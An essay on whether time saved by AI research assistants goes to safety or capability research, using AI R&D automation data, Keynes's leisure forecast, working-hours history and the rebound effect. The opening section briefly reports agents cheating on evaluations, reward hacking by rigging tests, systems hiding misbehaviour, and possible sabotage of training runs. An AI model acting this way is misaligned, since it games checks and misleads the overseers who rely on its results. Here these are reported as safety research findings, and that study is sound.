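# Do productivity gains from AI research assistants go to safety work or elsewhere?

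## The question and how to measure an answer

AI research assistants are AI systems that do part of a researcher's work, such as searching the literature, writing code or running whole experiments. The companies that build AI use them heavily in AI research, where they reduce the time people spend on a given task. It is not obvious where the saved time goes. Some may go to safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. Some may also go to making AI more capable, to work outside AI research, or to time off.

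The same assistants help with safety and capability work, so we can't tell which gains more from their arrival alone. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures that companies and governments could track, partly because there is so little data on this question. They note that automating routine tasks could give researchers more time to oversee AI systems, but add in a footnote that researchers could use that time to advance capabilities instead.

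### What the assistants do in late 2026

Claude led about 26 percent of AI research and development work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. The figure is rough because Claude models did the grading.

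In a safety research experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief) and inventing unsupported claims. For each fault, they ran five agents (programs in which a model acts step by step with tools) in parallel. Each agent read a shared literature survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, then chose a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour on one processor, sent it to an evaluator for a score, and began again, for up to 48 hours.

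Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, each with up to eight hours, proposed competing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost is easier to interpret, at about $4 an hour in model fees for an agent and $150 an hour for a researcher.

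People still chose the tests, and that seems to be where they matter most. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that humans play a pivotal role in creating new benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), particularly in coming up with ideas. When Chen and colleagues gave their agents ready-made benchmarks, starting from a human idea did not improve results. In late 2026, an assistant is therefore more likely to save researchers time on coding, running and tuning than on deciding what is worth testing.

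### Safety research and capability research

Capability research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. Safety research is meant to make them behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. Alignment research is the part of safety research that deals with what the systems aim at. Both capability and safety research go through the stages that Chan and colleagues describe for AI research in general: finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A tool that writes experiment code is as useful to a team training a larger model as to a team looking for signs of deception.

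Much research is also dual-use, meaning that it advances both safety and capability. A model that invents fewer claims is both safer and a better product. The same is true of a model that does less reward hacking, another of the ten faults in the experiment, in which a model exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. For example, stopping a coding agent from rigging its own tests makes it both less hazardous and a better programmer.

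Any count of safety work therefore depends on a rule for the mixed cases. The definitions above classify work by its purpose. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, classify it by effect and count anything that advances capability at all as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for any classification to track real effects. Classifying the same laboratory's work by effect will give a smaller share of safety work than classifying it by purpose.

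### Where a freed hour can go

Suppose an assistant saves a safety researcher an hour. It can go to:

- Leisure. The researcher goes home earlier or works at an easier pace.
- More of the same task. Someone who used to run two experiments a day runs six. The 150 or so methods that the agents tried per fault are an example, at a scale that Chen and colleagues say humans cannot match.
- Checking the AI's output. Agents produce more code and more experiments than people do, and somebody or something has to review them. Chen and colleagues threw out 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, which included building training data to imitate the test.
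- New projects in the same field, such as a safety question that the team had shelved for lack of time.
- A different field. The safety researcher helps a capability team, or the reverse, or leaves AI research for other work.

The employer can also use the saved hour to cut staff or hire fewer people. Chan and colleagues warn that this would leave fewer people to oversee the research.

Reviewing AI agents' work is hard to classify as either safety or capability research. An engineer who reviews an agent's code for the next big training run is doing quality control for capability research, but the same review might also catch an AI system sabotaging the run. More hours spent on review therefore do not by themselves mean more safety research.

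Who decides depends on the size of the choice. A researcher can choose how to spend a free afternoon, but the manager usually sets the team's plan for the next quarter. The company decides how many people each team can hire and how much computing power it gets. Computing power can be decisive, because a capability researcher with a free week and a good safety idea still needs processors to test it. Funders make similar choices for universities and nonprofit groups. Governments can impose duties on all of them. California, for instance, requires large AI developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, but it does not dictate how they divide their researchers between safety and other work.

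AI research assistants make decisions higher up in a company matter more. A person who works faster has some say in how to use the time saved, but agents work on whatever the company assigns its computing power to. Agents cost a few dollars an hour, so the company can afford many of them.

### Amount, share and relative progress

"More safety work" can mean an increase in any of three measures, and one can rise without the others. The amount is how much safety work people and their AI assistants do. The share is the fraction of all AI research effort that goes to safety. Relative progress is how far safety research has come by the time a given capability arrives, for example how good the tests for deception are when a model first becomes able to run a research project alone.

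Suppose a company has 100 units of research effort, with 6 on safety and 94 on capability. This split is based on the figure reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Each unit of effort yields one unit of output a year, and 94 units of capability output make up one capability step. At the start, a step takes a year, and the safety team produces 6 units of work in that year.

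Now suppose AI doubles everyone's output. The safety team produces 12 units a year, so the amount of safety work has doubled. Nobody has changed jobs, so the share is still 6 percent. Capability output has risen to 188 units a year, so a step now takes six months. The safety team produces 6 units in that time, the same amount per step as before.

Legislators, courts, standards bodies and the public now have six months to respond to each step instead of a year. Chan and colleagues point out that it already takes years to work out the effects of a new technology and a suitable response. These processes may not speed up along with the research.

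The outcome changes a good deal once people move, or once AI helps one kind of research more than the other:

| Case | Effort, safety / capability | Safety output per year | Time per capability step | Safety output per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 / 94 | 6 | 12 months | 6 |
| AI doubles all output, nobody moves | 6 / 94 | 12 | 6 months | 6 |
| AI doubles all output, half the safety effort moves to capability | 3 / 97 | 6 | 5.8 months | 2.9 |
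| AI doubles all output, half the capability effort moves to safety | 53 / 47 | 106 | 12 months | 106 |
| AI doubles capability output but raises safety output only by half, nobody moves | 6 / 94 | 9 | 6 months | 4.5 |

If the company uses AI to do the same amount of safety work as before with half the effort, relative progress falls by slightly more than half. If it uses the same technology but moves the effort saved on capability work to safety, capability advances at its old pace with nearly eighteen times as much safety work behind each step. In the last row of the table, the amount of safety work rises by half and safety's share of effort stays at 6 percent, but each capability step has a quarter less safety work behind it. To make up the loss, the company would have to raise that share to nearly 8 percent.

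The ratio does not show whether 6 units of safety work per step were ever enough. If more capable systems are harder to make safe, each step needs more safety work than the last, so safety work will fall behind what is needed if the ratio stays constant.

The example treats output as proportional to labour, which is too simple. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work for AI capabilities to advance twice as fast. Capabilities grow through better methods and more computing power for training. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery varies with the square root of their product. If experiment compute also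 stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings Cotra's very uncertain estimate for late 2026 to about ten times. Staff reports of a tenfold gain are therefore compatible with a measurement that shows progress at twice the old pace.

### What the yardsticks miss

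Measuring how researchers spend their hours comes closest to answering the original question. Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts the activity on a researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. It would miss thinking that people do away from the screen, and a shift in hours may reflect a new company priority rather than AI. Surveys are cheaper and allow a direct comparison of, for example, the speed-ups that a safety team and a model-training team report. However, people judge their own productivity badly and may stop counting a task as theirs once AI does it.

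Headcount is easy to collect, since companies keep staff records and outsiders can estimate numbers from public profiles. But ten people with hundreds of AI agents count the same as ten people without any. Automation may not necessarily reduce headcount either, because as long as some step still depends on people, their work may become more valuable and a company may hire more of them.

Compute (computing power) covers both the work of agents and the experiments that people run. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a statement that Wheatley (2026) quotes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models does, so safety's share of compute is not a direct measure of the overall effort, as IT之家 also reports from Anthropic's disclosure. Measuring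 spending partly corrects this by putting wages and compute into one unit. However, spending changes with the price of chips, and it counts wasted money the same as money used well.

Counts of output have become less reliable as output has become easier to produce. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder noted that the real gain in productivity is unclear. Counts of papers have the same problem. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents a system that generates an idea, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop that accepted 70 percent of submissions, and Clune warns of overloaded reviewers and noise in the literature. Secrecy probably skews the count as well. Anthropic blacked out most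 of the evidence that evaluators found most informative in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could speed up other developers. If companies hold back capability findings for that reason and publish safety findings more freely, a count of papers will make safety's share look larger than it is.

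The remaining measure is results, which bear most directly on relative progress but are hard to interpret even for capability. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Another candidate, pretraining loss, measures how well a raw model compresses text, but it leaves out the second stage of training, when models learn to write code and solve science problems (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

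Progress on safety is harder to measure. Benchmarks exist for well-known faults, such as the ten in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but a system that hides its misbehaviour can look safer without being safer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that errors in automated alignment research are likely to be harder to spot than errors in human work. Agents could then produce many encouraging results that lead researchers to believe a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent was trying to deceive them.

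## Keynes's forecast of leisure and the history of working time

For two centuries machines have reduced the labour needed to make most things, and economists have fairly good records of what people did with the time saved. The best-known forecast of how people would use that time, John Maynard Keynes's essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), predicts that within a century they could take much of the gain as leisure and work fifteen hours a week. Output has grown about as fast as the British economist expected, but working hours have fallen far less than he predicted.

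### The argument of 1930

Keynes started from compound growth. He thought living standards had never risen much for long before 1700, because there were few important inventions and capital did not accumulate. After that, both inventions and capital built on themselves. To illustrate this, he traced Britain's foreign investments back to the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain in 1580. At 3¼ percent a year, every pound of it had grown to about £100,000.

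Keynes then reasoned that capital growing at 2 percent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and that technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 percent a year. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which implies growth of about 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year.

Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel regardless of what their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only if satisfying them puts them above others. He expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then to prefer spending their energy on non-economic purposes. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. The argument is weakest here. His main answer was that morals would change and society would stop admiring people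 who pursue wealth for its own sake.

Keynes allowed for fifteen hours of work a week because he thought that most people, out of habit, would still need some work to be contented. They would share whatever was left in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". He assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. He also expected temporary job losses along the way, which he called technological unemployment, because people would find ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it.

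### What happened to output and hours

*The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) compares Keynes's forecast with British data up to 2011. *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) follows the US workweek from 1830 to 2012, and Ramey and Francis (2009) estimate how Americans divided their time between paid work, school, housework and leisure from 1900 to 2005.

| Measure | Around 1930 | End of the series | Keynes's forecast |
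|---|---|---|---|
| British output per person (1931 = 100) | 100 | 515 (2011) | 400 to 800 |
| British men's paid hours per year | 2,500 | 1,840 (2011) | 780 |
| American workweek, hours per worker | 47 | 38.5 (2012) | 15 |
| American leisure, hours per week per person aged 14 and over | 39.5 | 40.6 (2005) | no figure |

When Keynes wrote, it was reasonable to extrapolate a steep fall in working hours. The American workweek had dropped from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and it fell further to just under 39 by 1970. According to Friedman's figures, the decline then stopped, and the workweek was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012.

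Keynes's predictions of shorter hours and higher living standards were also harder to combine than they look. Ramey and Francis put American productivity at 5.6 times its 1930 level by the time of their study. At that level, a worker could have matched the output of a 47-hour week in 1930 in about eight and a half hours. But a fifteen-hour week would have produced only about 1.8 times as much as the old week, so Americans who worked those hours would have given up most of the rise in living standards that Keynes predicted.

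The fall in hours per worker overstates the gain in free time, because the share of people in paid work rose. Ramey and Francis find that the average American worker's week shrank from 53 hours in 1900 to under 38 in 2005, but average paid work per person aged 14 and over fell only from 27.7 hours to 23. Among people aged 25 to 54, the average did not fall, because women's hours rose from 8 to 26 while men's fell from 49 to 37.

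Teenagers are an even clearer example of saved time not going to leisure. Between 1900 and 2005, paid work by Americans aged 14 to 17 fell from about 21 hours a week to 3, while their schoolwork, averaged over the whole year, rose from 6 hours to 24. People 65 and over gained by far the most leisure, about 14 hours a week. For the whole population, leisure grew by 10 percent over the century and by 3 percent after 1930.

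Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, estimate a larger increase in leisure between 1965 and 2003, of roughly 6 to 9 hours a week for American men and 4 to 8 for women. Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Ramey and Francis count most child care as housework, for instance, and treat only playing with and talking to children as leisure. The choice of years also matters, because Ramey and Francis find that leisure peaked around 1980 and then declined.

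### Europe and America

Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that yearly hours per person across 25 countries fell by about 0.46 percent a year from 1870 to 1998. The United States and Canada were outliers in the decades after the Second World War, with roughly stable hours per person. Even there, hours per worker kept falling while more people took jobs. Boppart and Krusell conclude that Keynes correctly predicted that hours would fall but greatly overestimated how much. Hours would have had to fall by nearly 1.2 percent a year to get from 2,500 a year to 780 in a century, about two and a half times as fast as they did.

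Europe and the New World had similar technology but ended up with different amounts of leisure. *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (Huberman and Minns, 2005) compares Europe with the United States, Canada and Australia. Europeans worked more hours a year in 1870, but their hours then fell by 0.53 percent a year, against 0.36 percent in the New World, and dropped below the New World's in the mid-1970s. Days off account for much of the difference. Europeans already had more than twice as many around 1900, and in 2000 longer holidays accounted for 45 percent of the gap in yearly hours between Germany and the United States.

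Income does not explain this. When output per person reached about $5,000, in 1910 in the United States and in 1950 in France, the American working year was 30 percent longer. Huberman and Minns attribute shorter hours partly to workers' political power. Before 1913, hours fell more where more men voted, and after 1970, they fell more where more workers belonged to unions. They estimate that the Dutch workweek in 1880 would have been about two hours shorter if voter turnout had been 65 percent, as in France, instead of 20 percent, though that estimate is statistically weak. They also argue that low population density shortened commutes in the New World, which made long working years easier to accept. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, draws on the history of New Zealand to dispute both their method and their conclusions, and the dispute centers on government policy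 there.

### Leisure that came as retirement

Weekly and yearly hours leave out retirement. Crafts estimates lifetime hours of paid work for a British man aged 20 by subtracting expected years of retirement from remaining life expectancy and multiplying by yearly working hours. In 1931 that gives 42.4 working years at 2,500 hours, or about 106,000 hours. In 2011 it gives 43 years at 1,840 hours, or about 79,000. The time left for leisure and housework, after paid work and eight hours of sleep a night, rose by 58 percent, from about 169,000 hours to 268,000.

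Keynes made no lifetime forecast, so Crafts constructs one from what experts believed in the 1930s, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65, and little improvement in life expectancy at older ages. This gives an increase of 53 percent, slightly less than what actually happened. But leisure alone rose by only 42 percent in Crafts's central estimate, compared with the 56.5 percent Keynes would probably have expected, because men took on much more housework as married women entered paid jobs. Crafts calls the figure for men's housework in 1931 an educated guess.

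Part of this time comes from longer lives rather than from machines. Expected retirement grew by 11.7 years between 1931 and 2011, and longer lives account for 8.8 of them. Ramey and Francis find something similar in the United States, where people born in 2000 have almost 50 percent more lifetime leisure than people born in 1890, nearly all of it because they live longer. As a share of hours lived after age 14, leisure rose from 23.5 to 25.6 percent.

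Longer retirement also gives people a reason to keep working full weeks before they retire. Crafts considers a man with a pension of two-thirds of his final salary who goes half-time at 55. By 65 he has lost five years' pay. His pension is then halved for the rest of his life, which brings his total loss to 8.8 years' pay at 1931 life expectancy, or 11 years' pay at 2011 life expectancy.

### Why hours did not fall further

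A rise in hourly pay has two opposing effects on working time. It makes people richer, so they can afford more time off (the income effect), and it makes each hour off more expensive in lost pay (the substitution effect). Keynes implicitly assumed that the income effect would be much stronger. Boppart and Krusell show that the long historical record fits preferences under which it is only slightly stronger. In their model, when productivity multiplies by a factor γ, hours multiply by γ<sup>−ν</sup> and consumption by γ<sup>1−ν</sup>, where ν measures how strongly people turn gains into free time. If ν is 0.2, for illustration, doubling productivity cuts hours by 13 percent and raises consumption by 74 percent. If productivity rises tenfold in a century, which is roughly the American pace since 1930, a fifteen-hour week would require ν to be about 0.5.

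This describes the pattern without saying why the income effect is so weak. Economists have proposed several reasons.

New wants are the most familiar explanation. People get used to a higher level of consumption and then need more to feel the same improvement. New goods also become hard to go without once everyone else has them. Friedman's examples are the telephone, which nearly half of American households had by 1930 and almost all have now, and the car, which became a necessity once cities grew up around it. People can spend a lot of income on these wants without feeling much richer.

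Keynes set aside relative needs, such as the desire for status, which growth cannot satisfy for everyone. If people want a better house than their neighbours have, a general rise in income leaves their relative positions unchanged, and anyone who cuts back on work falls behind.

Pay may also reward long hours directly. Huberman and Minns report that the economists Linda Bell and Richard Freeman argue that people who work longer move up the pay scale at their workplace, and that they gain more by doing so where pay is more unequal. On this view, Americans work longer than Germans partly because they gain more from it. Huberman and Minns found mixed results when they looked for the same pattern before 1913. Greater inequality went with longer hours in the United States and Canada, with shorter hours in Belgium, Denmark, Britain and Italy, and with no clear change in France, Germany, the Netherlands,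 Spain and Sweden.

People may also mind work less than they used to. In 1870 nearly half of American workers were farmers or farm labourers, and fewer than 5 percent were professionals or managers. Friedman reports that barely 1 percent now work on farms and more than a third are professionals or managers. In a 1985 survey that Ramey and Francis cite, Americans rated their jobs 7 out of 10 for enjoyment, compared with 4.9 for cleaning the house and 7.8 for watching television. But Friedman points out that the move away from farm and factory work began long before the 1970s, so it does not explain why the workweek stopped shrinking then.

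Friedman's main explanation is inequality. Output per person kept growing, but most families received little of the increase. Median family income in the United States grew 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 but only 0.3 percent a year from 1973 to 2012. People whose incomes barely rise have little reason to take more leisure. The timing of the slowdown in income growth fits the history of the American workweek well.

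This explanation fits other evidence less well. Inequality rose in nearly all rich countries, as Friedman acknowledges, yet hours continued to fall in most of them. If slow income growth kept people at work, the best-paid should have cut their hours most, but in Britain their hours rose. Crafts reports time diaries showing that men with little education went from about 41.5 hours of paid work a week in 1974 to 37 in 2014, while highly educated men went from 37 to nearly 39. Early in the twentieth century, the best educated had been the leisured class. In the United States, Aguiar and Hurst also found the largest leisure gains among less-educated adults. Status, rewards for long hours and enjoyable work explain this reversal more easily than stagnant pay does.

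### Washing machines and housework

Housework is a useful comparison because nobody pays for it by the hour. A household that buys a washing machine can keep all the time the machine saves. If employers and wages were the only things preventing the leisure Keynes forecast, time spent on housework should have fallen sharply as electricity, piped water and appliances spread.

For a long time, household appliances did not reduce time spent on housework. *Time Spent in Housework*, by the sociologist Joann Vanek (1974), compared American time-use surveys from the 1920s to the 1960s. Women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the mid-1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. They spent less time preparing food but more on shopping and child care. Washing machines made each load much quicker, but laundry took more time overall, apparently because families owned more clothes and washed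 them more often.

*More Work for Mother* (1983), by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, adds a second explanation, that the machines often replaced somebody other than the housewife. Stoves and piped water did away with chopping wood and hauling water, which had largely been jobs for men and children. Before home washing machines were common, many families sent their laundry out or hired a laundress. Once the family had a machine, the housewife did the washing herself. According to Friedman, domestic servants, including maids and laundresses, fell from 8 percent of the American labour force in 1870 to less than 1 percent today.

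Appliances can therefore save time even if housewives' total hours stay flat. If a laundress used to spend a day on a family's washing and the housewife now does it in half a day, the work takes half as long, but the housewife has less free time than before. The laundress has a day free, but she probably has to find another job. Appliances also made housework much less exhausting, which a count of hours doesn't measure.

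Ramey and Francis's series covers everyone, including women with jobs and men:

| Housework, hours per week | 1900 | 1930 | 1960 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 25 to 54 | 50.4 | 45.9 | 42.4 | 31.1 |
| Men aged 25 to 54 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 11.0 | 17.3 |
| Everyone aged 14 and over | 22.8 | 22.7 | 24.9 | 22.2 |

The average for the whole population rose by about two hours between 1900 and 1960, then fell almost to its 1900 level by the end of the century. The early figures for men and for women with jobs are uncertain because they come from a few small surveys.

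Women's housework fell by 19 hours a week over the whole period, and it fell fastest after 1965. In the same decades, average paid work among women aged 25 to 54 rose from 14 hours a week in 1960 to 26 in 2005. Part of the drop in housework was among housewives, and part came from the growing number of women with jobs, who do less of it. The influence may run both ways, since appliances also made it easier to hold a job. Even so, the time saved by appliances seems to have become free mainly once women had something else to do with it, and until then higher standards of housework took up much of it.

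### From households to research teams

Researchers with AI assistants resemble the highly educated workers whose hours went up in several ways. Many enjoy their work, and their pay and promotion depend on how they compare with others. Scientific credit is also close to a pure relative need in Keynes's sense, because most of it goes to whoever finds a result first. If a rival has the same assistant, a researcher who spends the saved hour at home falls behind. Much of the saved time therefore seems unlikely to become leisure, at least while the competition lasts.

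Research could plausibly expand in the same ways housework did. When an extra experiment takes little work, colleagues and reviewers may come to expect it, as families came to expect a clean shirt every day. A researcher who once relied on an engineer to write code may start writing it with an AI assistant. As with the laundress, the time saved would then be the engineer's, and its use would depend on what the engineer did next.

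Other parts of the history apply poorly to AI research. Working hours fell over the long run because hourly pay rose along with productivity. A salaried researcher whose AI assistant doubles the team's output does not usually get double the salary, so much of the income effect is missing. A housewife could also decide how clean the house should be, while a researcher's employer makes most comparable choices. The European holidays are a closer parallel here, because workers won many of them collectively, through unions and laws. AI agents can also keep running experiments overnight, whereas a washing machine needs someone to load it.

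The records divide time into paid work, school, housework and leisure, but they don't divide paid work by purpose, so they can't show whether freed time goes to safety or capability research. People mostly put freed time into whatever they already wanted or had good reason to do, such as schooling for American teenagers and paid jobs for women. In a laboratory that promotes people for making models more capable, the same tendency would favor capability research. It would favor safety research only if researchers could also build careers in it and get the computing power it requires.

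## Jevons and the rebound effect

When washing machines made laundry easier, families washed more clothes, so the machines saved less time than expected. Economists have studied this pattern most closely in energy use. A car that burns less fuel per mile is cheaper to drive, so its owner drives more and saves less fuel than expected. Economists call this the rebound effect. If drivers drive so much more that they burn more fuel than before, the result is called backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons.

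### Jevons on coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect that using coal more efficiently would reduce the amount burned. People who feared that Britain would run short of cheap coal were often told at the time that better engines and furnaces would make it last longer. Engines had plenty of room to improve, since even a good one got only about a sixth of the possible work out of its coal.

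One of Jevons's examples is a blast furnace that needs less coal for each ton of iron. The ironmaster's profits rise, which attracts new capital to the trade. The price of iron falls, buyers want more of it, and eventually the new furnaces burn more coal than the old ones saved. Cheap iron also helps other industries grow, and they burn coal too. Jevons reports that Scottish ironmakers cut their coal use per ton of iron to less than a third of its earlier level, and that their total coal use then rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold.

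The steam engine had a similar history. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so, Jevons wrote, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." Between 1769 and 1830, engineers raised the average work done per bushel of coal nearly eightfold, and steam power spread. Jevons expected further improvements to open up uses that were still slightly too expensive, such as steam ploughing.

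Jevons made an exception for household coal, about a third of the total. He thought that if families burned less at home, most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground for later generations. A manufacturer who saved coal would make more profit and have a reason to expand, so that coal would not stay in the ground. He saw the same principle in labour. Sewing machines reduced the work in each garment, yet seamstresses often earned more because demand for the cheaper clothes grew so much.

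In 1936 Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). The Scottish figures show that coal use rose after the furnaces improved, but railways and a growing population would have raised demand for iron anyway.

### The arithmetic

Rebound is the fraction of the expected saving that fails to appear:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

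*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10, but cheaper cooling leads to 1 kilowatt-hour of extra use. The actual saving is 9, so the rebound is 10 percent.

The size of the rebound depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use of something rises when its price falls by 1 percent. Suppose fuel is the only cost of driving, the price of fuel stays the same, and the elasticity of demand for driving is a constant, n. If efficiency rises by a factor of k, each mile costs 1/k as much, and people drive k<sup>n</sup> times as far. Each mile also needs only 1/k as much fuel, so total fuel use changes by a factor of k<sup>n</sup> × 1/k, or k<sup>n−1</sup>.

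If nobody drove further, fuel use would fall to 1/e of its old level. Putting both figures into the definition gives a rebound of (e<sup>n</sup> − 1)/(e − 1). The table shows what happens when efficiency doubles, with the old levels of driving and fuel use both set to 1.

| Elasticity (n) | Miles driven | Fuel use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
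| 1.2 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 130% (backfire) |

Backfire begins when the elasticity, n, passes 1. Spending on fuel rises and falls with fuel use, because the price of fuel has not changed. For very small improvements the rebound equals n, so economists often use an estimate of the elasticity as their estimate of the rebound.

Under the formula, Jevons's figures of a threefold gain in efficiency and a tenfold rise in coal use imply an elasticity of about 3, or more after accounting for the other costs of making iron. Economists rarely find elasticities close to that for energy today, so other factors probably caused much of the growth in Scottish iron.

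### From one machine to the whole economy

The formula covers only direct rebound, which is extra use of the service that became cheaper. Indirect rebound comes from how people spend the money they save. A driver who spends it on a flight offsets much more of the energy saving than one who spends it on books.

Economy-wide rebound adds the effects on prices and growth. If Americans need less oil, the world price falls and people elsewhere buy more. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that this price effect cancels 20 to 30 percent of the saving in oil markets. The effect is larger when producers respond little to price, because they keep selling nearly the same amount as the price falls. It cannot reach 100 percent as long as producers respond at all. Greater efficiency can also speed up economic growth or shift production towards industries that use a lot of energy. Jevons relied heavily on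 this growth effect, which is the hardest part to measure.

### How large the rebound is

Direct rebound is fairly small for the services economists have studied best. *The Rebound Effect* (2007), Steve Sorrell's review for the UK Energy Research Centre, estimated that it is usually below 30 percent for heating, cooling and car travel in rich countries. Gillingham and colleagues selected newer studies that used stronger methods, such as experiments or tracking the same households over time. Most of those studies estimated direct rebound for driving and household electricity at between 5 and 25 percent.

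Some programmes change more than efficiency. In a field experiment by Lucas Davis, American households received efficient washing machines that were also larger and gentler on clothes. The households washed only slightly more clothes, mainly by putting more in each load. A Mexican programme helped people replace old appliances, but the new refrigerators cut electricity use by only 7 percent, and the new air conditioners increased it. Gillingham and colleagues caution that the new machines may have been better in other ways, and that the subsidies left people with more money to spend.

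The economy-wide estimates are much higher. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies. In 21 of them, researchers simulated an economy with and without an efficiency gain, using models in which prices adjust in every market. The average rebound in these studies was 58 percent. The other 12 studies used a mix of simpler models and statistical analysis of past data, and their average was 71 percent. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may remove more than half of the expected energy saving.

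Estimates vary widely around these averages. The rebound was about 130 percent in one simulation for Scotland but about 30 percent in another for the whole United Kingdom, largely because Scotland exports so much electricity to England and Wales. For China between 1980 and 2010, a single team got 208 percent with one statistical method and 77 percent with another.

### How common backfire is

Gillingham and colleagues do not expect the total rebound to exceed 60 percent in most cases, though they call this a subjective assessment. That limit is close to the averages in the later review by Brockway and colleagues. The reviews still differ partly because they count different things. Both use a simulation of the world economy by Terry Barker and colleagues, but Gillingham's team takes the 21 percent macroeconomic rebound in 2020, while Brockway's takes the total rebound of about 50 percent in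 2030.

They disagree on how seriously to take the estimates near or above 100 percent. Gillingham and colleagues see little support for backfire. They argue that energy mostly works alongside labour and capital and does not easily replace them, so cheaper energy services should not cause a large shift towards energy. They also doubt the historical evidence, because nobody can observe the same economy without the efficiency gain. Simulations do not settle the question either, because their results range from negative rebound to massive backfire depending on the assumptions.

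Brockway and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems but find it significant that such different methods give large rebounds. They add that simulations may underestimate the rebound, because modellers usually assume that a new technology saves only energy, when in practice it may also save labour and capital and so add more to growth. They consider a study of the United States from 1973 to 2016 especially promising because it needs few prior assumptions. It found a rebound of about 100 percent after four years.

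Lighting has the longest record. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012), Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimate that the price of light in Britain fell about 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000 while total use rose about 40,000-fold, so real spending on light must have grown about thirteenfold. Some of that growth came from a larger and richer population, so they separate the effect of price from that of income. They find that the price elasticity rose to 1.7 in the nineteenth century, well into the range for backfire, and fell quickly in the twentieth.

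This suggests that backfire is more likely while people are still finding new uses for a technology. Sorrell reached a similar view in a 2007 review. He found no evidence that efficiency routinely raises energy use across the economy, but considered backfire more plausible for general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, particularly early in their spread. Backfire is much less likely with home insulation, because households have little use for more warmth once their rooms are comfortable.

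### Cheaper AI, more AI

AI is a general-purpose technology in an early stage, and its price has fallen fast. Developers pay for language models by the token, a short piece of text, often part of a word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, almost entirely because of better software and model design. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis) estimates that the price of a given level of ability fell roughly a thousandfold. But in earlier results from this research, presented by Fradkin (2025), the average price users paid had stayed fairly flat, presumably because they kept moving to better models.

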